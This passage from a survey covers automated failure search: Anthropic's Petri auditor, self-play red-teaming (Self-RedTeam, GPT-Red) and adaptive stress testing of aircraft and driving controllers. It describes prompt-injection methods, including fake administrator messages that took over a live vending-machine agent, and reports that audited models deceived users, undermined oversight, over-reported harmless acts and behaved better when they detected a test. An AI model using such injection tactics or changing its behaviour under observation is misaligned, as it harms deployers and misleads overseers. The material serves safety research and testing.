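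The auditor writes the user's messages, invents tools for the target and makes up their results. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can roll back to an earlier point and try something else, much as random search discards a change that doesn't help. But the auditor decides when to do this by reading the conversation, without a numerical score. A judge model scores the transcript only at the end.

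When a target refused, early auditors kept asking in similar ways or applied more pressure, which usually led to more refusals. They continued doing this until Anthropic rewrote their prompt to encourage earlier rollbacks.

The first release included 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic tried on 14 target models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, giving 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores per target. The judges rated each conversation on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user and cooperation with misuse. In some conversations, targets deceived or undermined oversight. Some also tried to report their employer for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since the totals depend on which scenarios the seeds describe.

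A bigger problem is that the target may detect the test and behave better than it would in normal use. The auditor's messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and some simulated messages had dates from before the target's training data ended. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, rewrote many of the old ones, and introduced a second model that checks each of the auditor's moves and returns unrealistic ones for rewriting. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds and the checker together reduced how often the target's output stated that it was in a test by a median of 47.3%. The figure doesn't count cases where the target detected the test but its output didn't mention it.

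The added realism also hid the opportunities for misbehaviour among ordinary material, and some targets missed them. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the new version, but this may only be because they overlooked the opportunities.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Version 3.0 has an add-on that runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software of its real deployment, which should give the target fewer signs that it is being tested.

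The search also depends on people to think of scenarios. When Petri first came out, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* now automates scenario writing by using a language model to turn a plain description of a behaviour into seed instructions and a scoring rubric. A person still has to name the behaviour, so the program won't search for a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

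An auditor could also learn which conversation to continue. *Value Probes* (2026) treats an audit as a sequence of decisions and trains a model to predict how promising each conversation is. A beam search then uses these predictions to keep several of the best conversations at each step. The predictor can learn from conversations with smaller models, so it is ready before the audit of the real target begins.

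## Training the searcher and the target against each other

The trained searchers described so far learned to attack a fixed target. If the developer then trains the target on the prompts they found, the target learns to resist those prompts but may still fail on slightly different ones. In self-play, both models keep learning. The searcher earns a reward when it makes the target fail by changing only what the rules allow an attacker to change. The target earns a reward when it resists the attack and still finishes the user's task. Without the second condition, the target could earn the full reward by refusing everything.

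### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe self-play as a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. The searcher q writes a prompt x, the target p writes a response y, and a reward model gives the pair a number r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The target tries to raise the average of this number and the searcher tries to lower it:

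min over q, max over p: average of r(x, y)

The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that, at such an equilibrium, the target's average reward is at least 0 for every prompt, including prompts the searcher never writes. They assume that a plain refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, scores exactly 0.

The result follows because, at equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone. The target could score 0 by refusing every prompt, so its equilibrium average is at least 0. The searcher could send any one prompt every time, so no prompt can give the target less than that average. The target therefore averages at least 0 on every prompt.

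An average of 0 still allows some harmful responses. For example, a target whose responses to a prompt score 1 half the time and −1 the other half meets the condition. *MAGIC* (2026) makes this objection and claims that in its own version of the game, where the target moves second, every response is guaranteed to be safe. The objection applies only to prompts that the searcher doesn't use at equilibrium. If the target sometimes gave a response scoring below 0 to a prompt that the searcher does use, it could raise its average by refusing instead.

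The theorem's other conditions are harder to meet. "Safe" means that the reward model gives a score of at least 0, so a harmful response counts as safe if the reward model mistakenly scores it 0 or higher. The searcher also has to find the prompts that produce the target's worst responses, because training doesn't push the target to fix a weakness that the searcher misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

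### Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam uses one language model as both the searcher and the target. As the searcher, it rewrites plain requests, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. As the target, it responds to the rewritten request without seeing the searcher's reasoning. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The target loses reward for helping with a harmful request and for refusing a harmless one.

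These rewards differ from those in the theorem. The target gets the full reward, instead of 0, for refusing a harmful request. The searcher also gets a bonus for keeping the intent of the original request. This bonus isn't subtracted from the target's reward, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family. On a collection of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful responses to 74.2% of the requests, the model trained on fixed attacks to 50.5%, and the self-play model to 37.2%. The plain requests used in training came from the same collection, which may have helped both trained models. On a collection of well-known jailbreaks, the two trained models did about equally well, giving harmful responses to 10.4% after training on fixed attacks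 and 10.6% after self-play.

They also tested the models against three automated attacks that start a new search for each request. PAIR revises a single prompt, AutoDAN optimises one, and X-Teaming plans a conversation of several turns. The table shows the attack success rates before and after self-play.

| Target | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
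| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Self-play helped in every case, but X-Teaming still succeeded on most requests, so the trained models are clearly far from the equilibrium in the theorem. X-Teaming's attacks take several turns, while the searcher in training wrote only one message, so self-play did not train the target against multi-turn attacks.

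### One round of GPT-Red's training

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to protect its models against prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's rules with a message. In an indirect injection, an attacker puts the text in something an AI agent will read as it works, such as an email, web page or file. The model receives this text in the same stream as the user's instructions.

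Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained a searcher of that name. One round of training works as follows.

1. The training program picks a task, such as finding an answer in a company's files, and one of several targets to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the searcher may insert text, usually the result of one tool call, and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
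3. The searcher drafts an attack, tries it on the target, looks at what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
4. The program checks that the final attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the target continues its task from that point.
6. The searcher earns a reward if the attack reached its goal, and the target earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
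7. Reinforcement learning updates both models. The trial runs from step 3 do not count.

Most tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary training material, which the researchers turned into attack scenarios by letting the searcher edit one part, either a single tool result or a few unprotected files. The searcher usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the text it will replace. It can send the target a limited number of queries, and it often receives the target's token probabilities and sometimes a full transcript of the target's work. This is score-based access with considerable extra information, and an outsider attacking a commercial service would normally have less.

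GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

### Revising an attack or starting again

Wallace and colleagues tested whether it helps to let the searcher revise its attacks. The searcher, a language model without special training in attacks, had to make the target, a GPT-5 model, break its instructions. The searcher made either N independent attempts or N sequential ones, where it saw the result of each before writing the next. A task counted as solved if any attempt worked. Sequential attempts solved more tasks for the same number of queries, and the gap grew with more queries.

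This is again the difference between random guessing and random search, and it matters most on hard tasks. Suppose each independent attempt has a 20% chance of working on half of the tasks and a 0.1% chance on the other half. Twenty attempts per task would solve about 50% of all tasks, but a hundred would solve only about 55%, because the first twenty solve nearly all the easy tasks and the next eighty solve few of the hard ones. A searcher that learns from its failures can raise its chances on the hard tasks.

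GPT-Red found some efficient ways to use its queries. In one example, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by splitting the remaining possibilities into groups with each query. If every query has two possible outcomes, 14 queries are enough to identify any of the 10,000 PINs, while trying them one by one takes about 5,000 on average. In another example, it wrote a program that sent five versions of an attack to the target five times each and counted the results. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. Repetition matters because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single success may be luck.

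### Tests outside the training scenarios

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post published in July with the paper, compares GPT-Red with human testers. The comparison used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, which OpenAI recreated on its own systems with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

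Some of GPT-Red's lead over the human testers comes from its ability to test attacks before submitting them. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as a searcher, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. With queries it did much better, but not as well as GPT-Red. The post describes the measure as the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, while the paper describes it as an average attack success rate. If the human figure is an average over individual attacks, it understates how many scenarios the human testers solved between them. Wallace and colleagues add that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

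GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs. The agent takes messages from customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live machine, using messages that falsely appeared to come from an administrator.

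The vending machine attack is a transfer attack with an unusually good substitute, because the simulation closely matched the real agent. An outsider would first have to build such a simulation. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

A further test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks of stealing data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Each searcher had three independent runs, and could choose which task to attack and carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Both searchers had the same tools, which suggests that the training added more than familiarity with the query tool.

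### How well GPT-5.6 resists

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training the next model, GPT-5.6. In the recreated competition, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. On direct injections, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of attempts. It also reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

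The 4% figure is an average over attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios. The real share is probably lower because scenarios differ in difficulty.

GPT-5.6 scored lower on other tests. Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on datasets held out of training and on coding tasks, a field they had left out entirely. Its scores on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. They warn that grading errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests, so successful attacks don't account for all of the shortfall.

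GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But these were old attacks written for other models, so the test didn't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists a person who can change an attack after seeing it fail.

GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, so its low success rate is more informative than the result of a test with old prompts. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's own attacks and may have learned to recognise patterns in them. An adaptive attack, such as a new searcher trained against GPT-5.6 itself, would be a harder test. But the tests left out the safeguards used in a real product, so the complete system may be harder to break.

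The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because the models differ in many ways and OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train the models between them. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Wallace and colleagues trained the same kind of target against three searchers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the target, and one that learned through self-play. The target trained with self-play improved fastest and became the most resistant to direct injections.

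OpenAI both trained and tested these models. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it, which is sensible but also prevents outside researchers from using it to check the results. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, take several turns or try to get harmful advice, so the results are weaker evidence about those attacks.

### Why the attacks become alike

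Mode collapse, which led Li and colleagues to add a reward for variety, also occurs in self-play. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same problem in earlier automated methods, which often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. When both models are learning, mode collapse also harms the target, because the target only learns to resist the attacks used against it.

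In principle, a target that keeps learning should make the searcher switch strategies. Suppose strategy A works 60% of the time and strategy B 50%. Against a fixed target, the searcher learns to use only A. If the target learns to resist A until A works only 20% of the time, B becomes the better choice. In a large self-play run by Wallace and colleagues, the searcher's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, and the searcher then switched to another.

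Liu and colleagues found that self-play produced much more varied attacks than training a searcher against a fixed target. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The searcher trained against a fixed target used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks from self-play.

When OpenAI trained a searcher by self-play against one target, early versions often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many targets that resisted different kinds of attack. No single strategy works well on all of them, so the searcher does better if it first probes each target for weaknesses.

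Wallace and colleagues trained a searcher against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks found for each target on the other eight. Many transferred poorly, which they take as evidence that the searcher had learned different strategies for different targets. This evidence is only indirect, because attacks that share a strategy can also transfer poorly if their exact wording was fitted to one target.

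### Tracing the loss of variety

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in the training loop where the searcher's attacks lose variety. The searcher had 14 billion parameters, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each of 24 iterations, the searcher wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a third model judged whether each attack succeeded. In the first of three runs, the target was also trained after every second iteration. In the second, the target was not trained. The third was the same as the first, except that the searcher's learning rate was halved.

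Tava measured variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between attacks written for the same request. The table gives this distance as a share of its value before training. It also shows how many attacks succeeded against the untrained target.

| Run | Variety left after 12 iterations | Variety left after 24 | Attacks that succeeded after 12 | Attacks that succeeded after 24 |
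|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models learn | 89.1% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Target frozen | 49.6% | 51.9% | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Both learn, searcher at half rate | 99.5% | 70.5% | 16.3% | 53.4% |

Training the target delayed the loss of variety by about six iterations but didn't prevent it. Halving the searcher's learning rate delayed it further, partly because the searcher learned everything more slowly.

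Tava suggests that the cause lies in the reward. For each attack, the training computes

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r among the 16 attacks on the same request. The update makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. An unusual success gets exactly the same value as one that resembles the other three, so nothing in the formula favours variety.

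From the first iteration onwards, the successful attacks were also more alike than the attacks as a whole. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. In the first run, attacks that began with the most common four words succeeded 35% of the time over iterations 7 to 12, compared with 21% for the others. If an opening with this advantage started with 10% of the attacks, and each iteration changed the shares in proportion to these success rates, it would have more than 85% after eight iterations. In the actual run, the most common opening made up 7% to 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% in iterations 21 to 24.

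The explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it by changing the reward. Tava also had only one run of each kind, and chance had a large effect early on. The first two runs had identical settings until after the second iteration, yet their variety already differed by 16 percentage points by then. The first run's late figures are more reliable, since three earlier runs with the same set-up ended with 60% to 64% of their variety. Some of the loss may be due to the attacks getting longer, because adjusting for length raises the first run's final figure from 55.2% to 68%.

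These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, possibly because the targets learned at different speeds. Tava's target got only about 12 small training steps every two iterations. The searcher's success rate against it kept rising, so training did not push the searcher to change strategy. In Self-RedTeam, the searcher and the target are the same model and train together throughout, so the target may have learned to resist attacks often enough that the searcher had to switch to new ones. The two studies also measured variety differently. Tava compared attacks on the same request, while Liu and colleagues counted tactics across many requests.

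Tava proposes adding a reward for attacks that differ from the others. If the attacks then became more varied but succeeded just as often, the reward would be the likely cause of the added variety, and developers could keep attacks varied without making them weaker.

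## Searching for the events that make a controller fail

A controller's actions change what it observes next, so a search for failures has to find a whole sequence of disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor errors. The effect of each disturbance depends on how the controller responded to the earlier ones. For example, if a pedestrian steps towards the road and the car brakes, the car is moving more slowly when the pedestrian takes the next step.

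With only ten possible disturbances at each of 50 time steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences. Each query is now a whole simulated run. The result often arrives only at the end, so the searcher can't easily tell which disturbances helped.

### Any failure, or the most likely one

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish two kinds of search. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances x that makes the system break a safety rule. Most-likely-failure search looks for the sequence that solves

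maximise p(x) over all x that break the rule

where p(x) is the probability density of the sequence under a model of the surroundings. Experts write this disturbance model or fit it to data. A third task, estimating how often the system fails, depends on all the failing sequences together.

Falsification alone can return useless results. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, and a search that accepts any failure will find it quickly. The probability p(x) constrains the search much as the perturbation budget does for images, but without a fixed limit. The search may use an extreme disturbance, but the disturbance's low probability counts against it.

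### Turning a safety rule into a score

A rule such as "the car must always stay at least 5 metres from the vehicle ahead" is either kept or broken, which tells a searcher nothing about how close a safe run came to failure. The usual remedy is to measure the margin by which the run keeps the rule:

score = smallest gap during the run − required gap

If the gap is 12, 9, 6 and 8 metres at four time steps, the score is the smallest gap minus the required 5 metres, or 6 − 5 = 1. If the smallest gap in another run is 4 metres, the score is −1 and the car has broken the rule. The searcher tries to push the score below zero, as it does with a classifier's margin.

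Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about events over time, extends this to more complicated rules. The resulting score is called robustness. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "at some point" takes the maximum. For example, two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They are safe as long as either distance is large enough, so the score is

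minimum over time of max(horizontal distance − 500, vertical distance − 100)

Aircraft that are 450 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically get max(−50, 80) = 80, which is safe but close.

The quantity with the largest values can dominate this score, a weakness that Corso and colleagues describe in general terms. When the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 4,500 whether their altitudes differ by 50 feet or by 500, so the searcher gets no information about altitude until the aircraft are close. A simpler score, the straight-line distance at the closest point, changes with both horizontal and vertical separation.

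### How adaptive stress testing rewards the searcher

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find a controller's most likely failure. The searcher controls the controller's surroundings and is trained to maximize a reward. Lee and colleagues describe one run as follows.

1. The simulator returns to a fixed starting state.
2. The searcher chooses a disturbance x for the current time step.
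3. The simulator applies it, the controller acts, and the simulation moves on by one step.
4. The searcher receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the density that the disturbance model gives to x in the current state s.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a failure occurs or time runs out. A failure earns a fixed reward R. A run without one costs the searcher the miss distance d, which says how far the run was from failure.
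6. The searcher uses the total reward to choose better disturbances in later runs.

The total for a run is

log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … + (R after a failure, otherwise −d)

Adding the logarithms of the densities gives the logarithm of their product. Since every failing run gets the same R, the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one. The penalty d matters early in the search, when no run fails, because it penalizes a near miss less than a run in which nothing happened.

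Suppose a vehicle leaves its lane once four gusts of wind add up to 4, and each gust is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. A single gust of 4 with three of 0 causes a failure, and so do four gusts of 1. The log-density of a sequence is a constant minus half the sum of the squares:

- one gust of 4: constant − 16/2 = constant − 8
- four gusts of 1: constant − 4/2 = constant − 2

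The difference is 6, so the second sequence has a probability density e⁶, or about 400, times as high. AST would return the run of moderate gusts. An engineer is far more likely to meet this run in practice and might overlook it when writing tests by hand.

The size of R also matters. Four gusts of 0 have a log-density equal to the constant, which is 8 higher than that of the single large gust. If the large gust were the only way to cause a failure, and R + d were less than 8, the searcher would get a higher reward by keeping all four gusts at 0. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this by giving a failure a reward of 0 and subtracting a very large number from every run that ends without one.

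### What the simulator must expose

AST treats the controller as a black box, but it needs a lot of control over the simulator. The simulator must be able to return to its starting state and advance by one step under a chosen disturbance. After each step, it must report the disturbance's probability density, whether a failure has occurred, and whether the run has ended. A developer with a simulator can arrange this, but an outside attacker can't control disturbances such as wind.

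Many simulators do not let other programs read their internal state or set disturbances directly. Lee and colleagues get around this by choosing the seed of the random-number generator at each step. A seed is a number that fixes all the "random" values that follow, so the searcher can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

Their searcher is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried.

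1. At each point in the tree, the searcher picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n). Here Q is the average reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the searcher has picked that seed, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds that it has rarely tried.
2. Now and then it adds a new random seed instead. A limit on the number of seeds, which grows more slowly than N, ensures that it returns to old seeds often enough to get useful averages. With the settings in the aircraft tests, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.
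3. When it reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree, it adds the sequence and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It updates the averages along the path and stores the best complete run so far.

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a tree. In a typical version, the network takes the simulator's state as input and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the searcher draws the next disturbance. Training moves the mean towards disturbances that led to higher rewards, so it can make small corrections, such as shrinking a disturbance that is slightly too large. Tree search can only replace that disturbance, because it chooses seeds, and even adjacent seeds such as 1000 and 1001 produce unrelated disturbances.

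### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used tree search on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their rate, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The searcher controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no such instruction. These pilots always obeyed instructions, but took five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds for later ones.

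The searcher ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions from 18 of those positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per position, it found them from 25 of 100. In a separate test with two aircraft, random simulation given the same computing time as tree search found no near mid-air collisions. The starting positions were already likely to lead to trouble, so these proportions are not estimates of the risk in flight.

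In one of the encounters, two aircraft crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so that pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In another, ACAS X instructed three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they kept getting closer without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem, which arises because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs.

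Other failures were less informative. In some, a pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do. The log-probability term can only rule out events to which the disturbance model assigns a low probability. This model left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first instruction, so it overestimated the probability of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft.

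The published densities are also a poor guide to which encounter is more common. The three-aircraft failure has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ and the altitude crossing has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the two encounters have different numbers of aircraft and time steps. Their densities are therefore products over different numbers of random values, which puts them in different units.

### Comparing two systems

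An engineer replacing an old system often wants to find cases that the new one handles worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs one simulator for each system, with the same seeds in both. The searcher receives the usual reward for making the first system fail, and the same reward terms with the opposite sign for the second system. It also receives the log-densities from both simulators.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each, or 27,000 in total.

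| Failure searched for | Paths with a failure | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

Comparing starting positions is better than comparing paths, since several paths from one position may be variations on the same failure. The result agrees with random simulations of about six million encounters, in which ACAS X had a 20% lower probability of a near mid-air collision. The differential search also shows where the new system is weaker. ACAS X issues its alerts later, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

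The search may favour the largest difference between the systems over the most likely failure, although the paper describes the paths it returns as the most likely ones. The reward keeps rising as the aircraft in the second simulator pass farther apart, even when they are already safe. If the distance is in feet, 1,000 feet of additional separation adds 1,000 to the reward, while making the disturbances 400 times as probable adds only 6 in each simulator.

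### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tests a simple driving program as it approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The searcher controls six numbers per pedestrian at each time step, which set the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning but had no random-simulation baseline. Rewards closer to 0 are better.

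| Starting situation | Tree search: simulator steps per run | Tree search: reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One pedestrian near the road | 4.9 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| 2. One pedestrian farther back | 18,500 | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| 3. Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. They multiplied the tree-search figures by 100 to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. Even then, the claim fails in the second situation, where reinforcement learning needed 43% as many steps. Compared with a single tree-search run, as in the table, it needed over 40 times as many steps in that situation. The tree-search count also stops at the first collision, while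 the reinforcement-learning count covers the training needed to reach a good solution.

Reinforcement learning found better-scoring collisions than tree search every time. One reason is that the seeds always produced a little sensor noise, which added up over a long run. Setting the noise to zero afterwards would have improved the tree-search rewards to −71, −15 and −104, still worse than those of reinforcement learning.

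However, a better reward in this study does not always mean a more likely failure. The reward at each step was −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, the size of a disturbance measured in standard deviations. In the gust example, the single gust of 4 would get −log 5 = −1.6 and the four gusts of 1 would get −4 log 2 = −2.8. The single gust would therefore get the better reward, although the four small gusts are about 400 times as probable. A reward of −M²/2 would have ranked them correctly, because the log-density of a normal distribution falls with the square of the distance.

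Only the second situation revealed a fault in the car. Its driving program ignored pedestrians until they were on the road, which left it too little time to brake. In the other two, the pedestrians walked into the car's path and were to blame. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

A searcher trained for one starting position must be retrained for the next. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a single network on a continuous range of starting positions and speeds. The network has a memory of its earlier disturbances, so it does not need to read the simulator's state. They divided the range into 32 regions and compared the network with a separate searcher run at the centre of each.

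Tree search found collisions at 21 of the 32 centres, and two kinds of separately trained network found them at 29 and 30. The general network found them at only 25 centres, but in all 32 regions when it could also try other starting points, so its perfect result comes partly from having more starting points. The general network also found collisions with better rewards, though with the reward of −M per step, the single gust of 4 and the four gusts of 1 would score the same.

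### Cheap simulators before costly ones

A detailed simulator may be too slow for the millions of steps that these searches take, so a searcher can start in a simplified simulator and use the detailed one only to refine and check what it has found. Earlier work passed information only from the simplified simulator to the detailed one, but Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, pass it in both directions.

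The searcher counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Once it has enough experience along its current path, it moves from the faster simulator to the slower one. If it then keeps meeting situations it hasn't learned about in either simulator, it returns to the faster one. Estimates from the slower simulator replace those from the faster one. At the end, the searcher discards any failure that can't occur in the slower simulator.

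Early in the search, this method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search that used only the more compute-intensive simulator. The advantage disappeared once both searches had converged. The test used a four-by-four grid in which the searcher tried to block or hit a simple moving target, and the less compute-intensive simulator ignored puddles that slow movement. The searcher and target have at most 256 combinations of positions, so the result is weak evidence about traffic or flight simulators.

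### Learned drivers and robots

Recent studies use similar searches on controllers that are neural networks. A recurring difficulty is exposing failures while keeping the scenarios plausible, the same problem that led to AST's log-probability term. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls balancing these two goals the central challenge of the field. *RCG* (2025) criticises methods that reward an adversarial vehicle for getting close to a collision, because they often make the vehicle drive unrealistically.

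*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) limits this by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the searcher's distribution of traffic differs from that of ordinary traffic. In its usual form, this penalty combines AST's log-probability term with a term that rewards variety. Li and colleagues used an objective with the same structure to keep their prompts fluent and varied.

*Dynasto* (2026) instead counts only failures that pass a validity check. It trains an adversarial driver with reinforcement learning, then replays that driver's behaviour from other starting conditions to find failures that training missed. In a simple two-dimensional highway simulator, it found about 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversarial driver alone with the same budget. This suggests that a searcher trained on one set of conditions misses many nearby failures.

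Language models can also direct the search. In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, 2026), one model writes scenarios for the driving simulator CARLA, and a second model gives it new advice only when the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving. Its collision hit rate was 90.79%, the highest of the methods tested. Ghazal also assessed its collisions as more often avoidable than those from other methods, which matters because a method can easily reach a high rate by writing scenarios in which the car cannot avoid a crash.

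*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests whether aiming the search at a particular controller helps. It created difficult scenes for two learned driving systems, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, and then trained each on those scenes. The table shows how often the systems collided in a closed-loop test, where the car's actions affect what happens next.

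| Additional training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scenes written by rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial scenes aimed at no particular system | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scenes aimed at the system being trained | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The general adversarial scenes did not help DiffusionDrive here, but they gave it the lowest collision rate in an open-loop test, which replays fixed events whatever the car does. A test that ignores how the controller affects its surroundings can therefore favour the wrong training data. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same distinction by testing six driving policies in scenarios where other road users react and in scenarios where they do not.

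Some searches for controller failures don't need a sequence of events. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to an object's shape before the robot starts and found shapes that caused severe failures in grasping, insertion and drawer opening. A model that processes images and text can choose which parts of the object to deform. For grasping, its choices led to failure in fewer steps than people's choices did. *ROBOGATE* (2026) also varies settings that stay fixed during the robot's task. This makes the search much smaller, but the search can't find failures that depend on the timing of events.

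### Opponents for a Go program

In a two-player game, the searcher can be the opponent. Its allowed set contains every legal move, so it needs no disturbance model. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it can also search possible continuations before each move. The number of visits measures how much it searches.

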